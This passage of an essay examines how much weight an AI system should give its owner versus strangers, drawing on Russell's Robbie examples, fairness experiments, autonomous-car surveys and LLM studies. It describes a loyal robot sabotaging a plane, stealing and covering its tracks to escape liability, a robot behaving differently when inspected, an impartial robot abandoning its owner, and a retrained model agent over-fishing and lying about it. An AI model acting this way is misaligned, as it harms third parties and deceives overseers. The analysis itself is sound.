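Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tried to measure all of these motives at once. In their game, one person chooses between two options, each giving between 1 and 5 points to the chooser and to a passive partner. The payoffs are random, which helps distinguish generosity from a dislike of inequality. In many older experiments the two looked the same, because people divided a fixed sum and a gift to someone with less also narrowed the gap. The researchers had 73 undergraduates alternate between making choices and predicting other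 people's, with about 120 responses each, and compared 526 utility functions. The best-fitting function has separate weights for one's own payoff, the partner's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that allow people's reactions to grow more or less than proportionally with the amounts.

Most participants put some positive weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own, and antisocial preferences were more common than earlier estimates suggested. Aversion to being ahead was stronger than aversion to being behind, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. But when participants predicted other people's choices, they initially expected aversion to being behind to be stronger, so a machine that learned about these students from their beliefs about one another would at first have overestimated their envy.

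Robbie could learn in the way Stanley and colleagues model human observers, by starting with a range of possible weights and revising their odds after each choice. In simulations, estimates of a player's altruism had a correlation of 0.886 with the true values after 24 rounds, but those players had no envy. With envy included, whether Robbie could tell the weights apart would depend on the exponents. If they were all 1, changes in the other three weights could offset a change in the weight on the partner's payoff, and every choice would stay the same. When the researchers allowed two utility functions instead of one, a differently built function fit 37 of the 73 participants better. Robbie's estimate of how much Alice envies Bob would therefore depend on such modeling choices as well as on what she does.

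### What ignoring envy would take away

Russell himself has doubts about ignoring envy and pride. He writes on page 231 that they may be essential to self-esteem, especially in their positive forms of self-respect and admiration for others. One might reply that if losing her standing leaves Alice ashamed and depressed, Robbie still counts that as a loss to her own well-being. But if Bob's success causes her distress, Robbie again has some reason to hold him back. Harsanyi's premise of goodwill helps only partly. Goodwill toward Alice is a reason to relieve her distress, and Robbie might do so by helping her become good at something. But when Robbie is dividing a fixed stock, it cannot give her more without giving Bob less.

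Russell also warns that envy and pride are so common that designers should think very carefully about the consequences of ignoring them. Fehr and Schmidt cite a study of roughly 10,000 people in Britain who, other things equal, were less satisfied with their jobs when workers like them typically earned more. Some of that dissatisfaction may be a sense of unfairness. Stanley and colleagues call the aversion to being behind envy, while Fehr and Schmidt treat it as part of a concern for fairness. We can't tell which it is from people's choices between outcomes.

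Harsanyi's list includes resentment, and excluding it would undermine Russell's answer to the charge that Robbie is unfair to kind people. Russell's answer was to add a term for any resentment Bob feels, which could give Bob an even split. If Robbie ignores resentment along with malice, Bob goes back to 4 units, however much he minds.

A narrower rule would avoid this. Robbie could treat any combined coefficient below zero, such as a negative C − E − P, as zero, so that he ignores ill will only where it outweighs affection. He could tell the sign of that number from Alice's choices, without working out how much envy lies behind it. The villagers' dislike would no longer count against their neighbor, and Bob's resentment would still get him an even split, because his affection for Alice outweighs it. But envy could still increase a person's share. The Alice who cares a good deal about Bob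 but also envies him would get 5.38 of the 10 units, instead of the 3.85 she would get if Robbie could identify and remove her envy.

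## How much weight people other than the owner should get

So far Robbie has served Alice and Bob equally. A robot that somebody has bought is in a different position, and for this case Russell uses an owner named Harriet. Suppose Robbie maximizes

U_owner + λ (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_n)

where U_1 to U_n are the utilities of everyone else and λ is the weight on non-owners. If λ is 0, Robbie is a loyal AI, which pursues only Harriet's preferences. If λ is 1, it is an impartial AI, which gives everyone's preferences equal weight and which Russell calls utilitarian. At 0.5 it would let Harriet lose one unit if that brought a stranger more than two.

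The weight λ belongs to the machine, whereas the caring factor belongs to the owner. If Harriet has a caring factor of C toward a selfish stranger, Robbie maximizes

w_H + (C + λ) w_S

where w_H is her well-being and w_S is the stranger's. A loyal robot whose owner has a caring factor of 0.5 therefore treats the stranger exactly as a robot with a λ of 0.5 and a selfish owner would. If Harriet is kind, loyalty may be enough. If she is spiteful, with a caring factor of −0.5, even a λ of 0.3 leaves the stranger with a weight of −0.2, and Robbie will hurt him to please her unless its designers exclude malice.

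### The trouble with loyal machines

Russell makes his case against loyal AI on pages 215 to 217. Harriet has forgotten her anniversary dinner and arranged to meet the secretary-general that evening. Her AI, Robbie, solves the problem by causing a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet has scruples, she would not want this, so a loyal Robbie would not do it. But if she cares about nobody else, Robbie has no reason to hold back, and it might also steal from online bank accounts for her.

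One proposed solution is strict liability, under which Harriet or the manufacturer pays for any harm Robbie does, just as a dog's owner usually pays if the dog bites a child. Russell answers that Robbie would make sure nobody found out. Suppose a theft would bring Harriet 100 and cost other people 110, and she must pay the full 110 if the theft is discovered. A loyal Robbie would refuse to steal only if the chance of discovery were above 91 percent. In effect, liability gives the victims a weight equal to the chance of discovery, which Robbie can lower by covering its tracks. Courts could set damages at ten times the harm, so that a 10 percent chance would be enough to deter the theft, but a machine that can fake a computer fault might get the chance below 10 percent.

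Much of what Russell worries about would be legal. In his example, Harriet's loyal robot, Robbie, cuts in line at the supermarket and walks past a man having a heart attack so that her ice cream won't melt. Russell expects that societies would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to close the loopholes such machines found. He thinks people leave most loopholes alone because they understand the moral principles behind the law or because they aren't clever enough to find them, and a lack of cleverness wouldn't stop a very capable machine.

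In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson objects that Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. He argues that if nearly everyone has one, the other robots will watch for violations and coordinate to discourage them, so cheating will be no more of a problem than with smart human servants. This is a good answer to line-cutting, which everyone in the line can see, but it is less helpful for the man with the heart attack unless he has a robot with him.

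Agents can also notice a violation without being able to stop it. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had five AI agents share a simulated lake, each with the goal of maximizing its own long-term fishing income. After each month's fishing, the agents saw what everyone had caught and discussed it. Five copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, kept the lake stocked for the full 12 months in all five runs, so agents with selfish goals can cooperate. The researchers then replaced one of the five with a copy they had trained on invented documents that described AI users as mostly exploiting others. None of the 15 groups with such a member lasted 12 months, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. In one run, the retrained agent took 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. It promised to keep to 10, then took 12 and called it unintentional. The others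 noticed and objected, but they could punish it only by fishing more themselves.

### The Somalia problem

Impartial AI has the opposite fault. On page 226, Harriet comes home hungry after missing lunch and asks Robbie for dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, that it is leaving now and that she should cook for herself. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. He objects on practical grounds that nobody would buy such a robot, so nobody would build one, and humanity would get no benefit from its impartiality.

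He notes that robots would probably coordinate to avoid all going to Somalia at once, so Robbie might not have to go. Even with coordination, an impartial Robbie would leave Harriet's kitchen whenever its work would do more good elsewhere, which would be most evenings while robots are scarce and many people are poor.

Russell suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society may have to compensate her if it wants Robbie to help other people. This works well in simple cases. If dinner is worth 1 unit to Harriet and Robbie could do 100 units of good elsewhere, anyone can borrow Robbie for the evening by giving her slightly more than 1, and even a loyal robot would agree to go. But the people in need usually can't pay, so taxpayers or donors have to, and Robbie will help only as much as they are willing to fund.

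Tying loyalty to price is harder to defend. If paying more gets a customer a robot with a lower λ, the richest customers get the robots that give everyone else the least weight. That may be acceptable if the robot just cooks for Harriet first, but not if it steals for her.

### Why one weight is not enough

Hanson also objects that any extra weight on Harriet could still lead Robbie to steal or cut in line for her. The theft brings her 100 and harms others by 110, so Robbie refuses only if 110λ is more than 100, which requires a λ above 0.91. The dinner is worth 1 to Harriet when strangers would gain 100 from Robbie's help, so Robbie stays only if 100λ is less than 1. That requires a λ below 0.01, so no single λ makes Robbie both refuse the theft and stay in the dinner case.

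Even a λ of 1 does not rule out theft. If Harriet is poor and her victim is rich, taking his money might benefit her by 110 and harm him by only 100, and an impartial Robbie that considered only these effects would take it. Russell considers a similar worry about a utilitarian who removes a living person's organs to save five others, and replies that such a policy would make life intolerably insecure for everyone. He also thinks that a machine with limited computing power may get better results by following moral rules than by working out every case. Both points are reasons to give Robbie a rule against stealing, whatever its λ.

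Another remedy is to use two weights, a high one for losses that Robbie causes and a low one for gains it could produce. With a weight of 1 on harm and 0.005 on help, the theft scores 100 − 110 = −10, so Robbie refuses. Leaving for Somalia scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so Robbie stays and cooks. In the comments on his review, Hanson seems to have objected that a large negative weight on harming people is the same as a large positive weight on helping them. A reader replied that a utility function can treat departures from the status quo asymmetrically. This is right, but the function then needs a definition of the status quo.

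Suppose Robbie helps Harriet write a job application, and she gets a job that would otherwise have gone to Bob. She gains 100 and he loses 110. Compared with what would have happened without Robbie, the gains and losses are the same as in the theft, yet few people would want Robbie to refuse to help. The difference is that the victim of the theft owned the money, while Bob had no right to the job. Robbie therefore has to know what people are entitled to, and no choice of weights will give him that knowledge.

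The man with the heart attack raises a different problem. Walking past him is a failure to help, so his interests get only the low weight. If survival is worth 10,000 to him, that still comes to 50 after weighting, so Robbie stops to help and lets the ice cream melt. But saving a life in Somalia also comes to 50, against 1 for Harriet's dinner, so Robbie leaves her again. People often deal with this by accepting a duty to help in emergencies they come across, while limiting how much they do for strangers in general. Robbie could do the same, perhaps by giving strangers elsewhere two hours a week. Unlike a weight, a limit keeps Robbie from leaving for good when the need is very great, but some people will die whom Robbie could have saved.

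### Who decides which harms count

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a system to maximize engagement on a social network and keeps running it after discovering that it has sharply increased political polarization. The system does what Mark wants, so it has direct alignment but not social alignment. Loyal AI has only direct alignment, so it considers other people only as far as its operator does.

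Korinek and Balwit think people disagree too much for society to have a complete ranking of outcomes, so in practice they count a system as socially aligned if it never goes against the choices on which society broadly agrees. This standard doesn't require a λ of 1, though an equally weighted sum of utilities is one of the benchmarks they discuss. A company's AI may take customers from a rival, for example, even though the rival loses heavily, because society accepts competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law. By the same reasoning, Robbie may help with Harriet's job application.

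If an owner were perfectly altruistic, even an AI loyal only to her would be socially aligned. But Korinek and Balwit warn that if she misjudged what other people wanted, or if they changed their minds, she would become a dictator. A company that chose the altruism coefficient λ for all its customers would run the same risk.

Since most operators are not perfect altruists, Korinek and Balwit recommend bans, taxes on harmful uses and rights that people can enforce in court. They also want society to impose some rules directly on AI systems, partly because an algorithm is easier to check for bias than individual loan officers are. Such rules could help with crimes that nobody can detect, since inspectors could test Robbie before Harriet buys it. The inspectors would still have to make sure Robbie behaved the same way when it was not being tested.

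### Would anyone buy an impartial machine?

The closest evidence on Russell's prediction about buyers comes from surveys about self-driving cars. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

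These answers are consistent with a λ well below 1, so they don't show that people want a λ of 1. A car sacrifices its passenger to save n pedestrians whenever λ times n is above 1, so any λ above 0.1 saves the ten. Respondents already strongly favored the sacrifice when it would save five. With a λ of 0.25, the car would sacrifice its passenger to save five pedestrians but not to save three.

Participants approved of cars that minimized deaths but were less willing to buy one. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers. Legally requiring cars to minimize deaths also made people less willing to buy, with a median likelihood of 21 under the requirement and 59 without regulation. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such a law could cause more deaths than it prevented,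 by delaying the switch to safer cars.

Later surveys found people more willing to buy cars that do not put their owners first. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan for *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022). In Britain, 55 percent thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46 percent would choose such a car for themselves. In Japan, 55 percent thought cars should always save pedestrians, and 57 percent would choose that car. Only 23 percent of the British and 16 percent of the Japanese would choose a car that always protected its occupants, but those shares rose to 57 percent in Britain and 40 percent in Japan when participants imagined that a young relative would often ride with them.

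Takaguchi and colleagues also found that people disliked having any single rule imposed on all cars, even one that favored owners. In Britain, 74 percent said they were likely to buy a driverless car when the question mentioned no rule, but only 47 percent said so if every car had to protect its occupants. Some respondents in the American surveys may therefore have resisted regulation because they did not want to lose the choice of rule.

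Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about several kinds of car. Forty-four percent would buy one that sacrificed the few to save the many, even when that meant sacrificing its owner, and 42 percent would buy one that put its owner first. Seventy-seven percent would buy a hybrid that protects its owner over pedestrians but saves the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk. A robot with a very small λ would behave like the hybrid, because it would never sacrifice its owner but would still prefer saving five strangers to saving one. The 35-point gap between the hybrid and the owner-first car is surprising, because both protect the owner in the same cases. Buyers may care what happens to strangers when their own safety is not at stake, or the description of the owner-first car as sacrificing pedestrians may have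 put them off.

All of these surveys asked people to imagine a product. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) points out that fully autonomous cars were still not for sale. The surveys also concern accidents in which the car will kill somebody whatever it does. They provide little evidence about whether people would buy a robot that left home to help strangers, and Russell's prediction seems more likely to be right on that point.

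### Rules and measurements for language models

AI companies have mostly used judgment and prohibitions, not numerical weights, to account for third parties. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to weigh the costs and benefits of its actions for other people as well as for users. It prohibits a few actions, such as helping to make biological weapons, whatever the benefit. Anthropic also gives Claude a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, which it distinguishes from intervening to prevent harms that nobody has asked Claude to address.

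OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The models should follow developers and users within limits that neither can override, and should never act directly to benefit humanity unless someone tells them to. This rules out Robbie's trip to Somalia. Both companies therefore treat harm differently from failure to help, as the two-weight remedy does.

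In the study that included the fishing game, Kumar and colleagues also measured whom models prefer to help, by having them choose between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The original Qwen3-32B had a preference score of 1.57 for helping the user over a third party. The score fell to 0.15 in copies trained on documents about exploitative users. These scores are not values of λ, because they don't measure how large a benefit to a third party would outweigh a given benefit to the user.

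The retrained copies had not become fairer, even though a score near zero might suggest impartiality. They helped more with malicious requests than the original model did, and less with harmless ones. The weight λ has the same limitation. It compares a machine's concern for other people with its concern for its owner, so it rises if the machine cares more about everyone else or less about its owner.

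Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated how much weight models put on their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The weight on other players' payoffs is close to an altruism coefficient, since the model is one of the players. The researchers gave models descriptions of 24 characters with different priorities and had the models play three games about shared resources and risks. A player who fails to plan ahead can look selfish, so the researchers estimated planning and other decision habits along with the weights.

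The models broadly followed the priorities in their descriptions, but the estimated weights varied between models and between games. A company that told a model to give strangers a certain weight therefore could not assume that it would apply the same weight everywhere. The company also could not rely on a standard test to check, because Abels and colleagues gave the models 15 established tests of such preferences and the results did not consistently predict how the models played. Estimates from one game better predicted play in the others.
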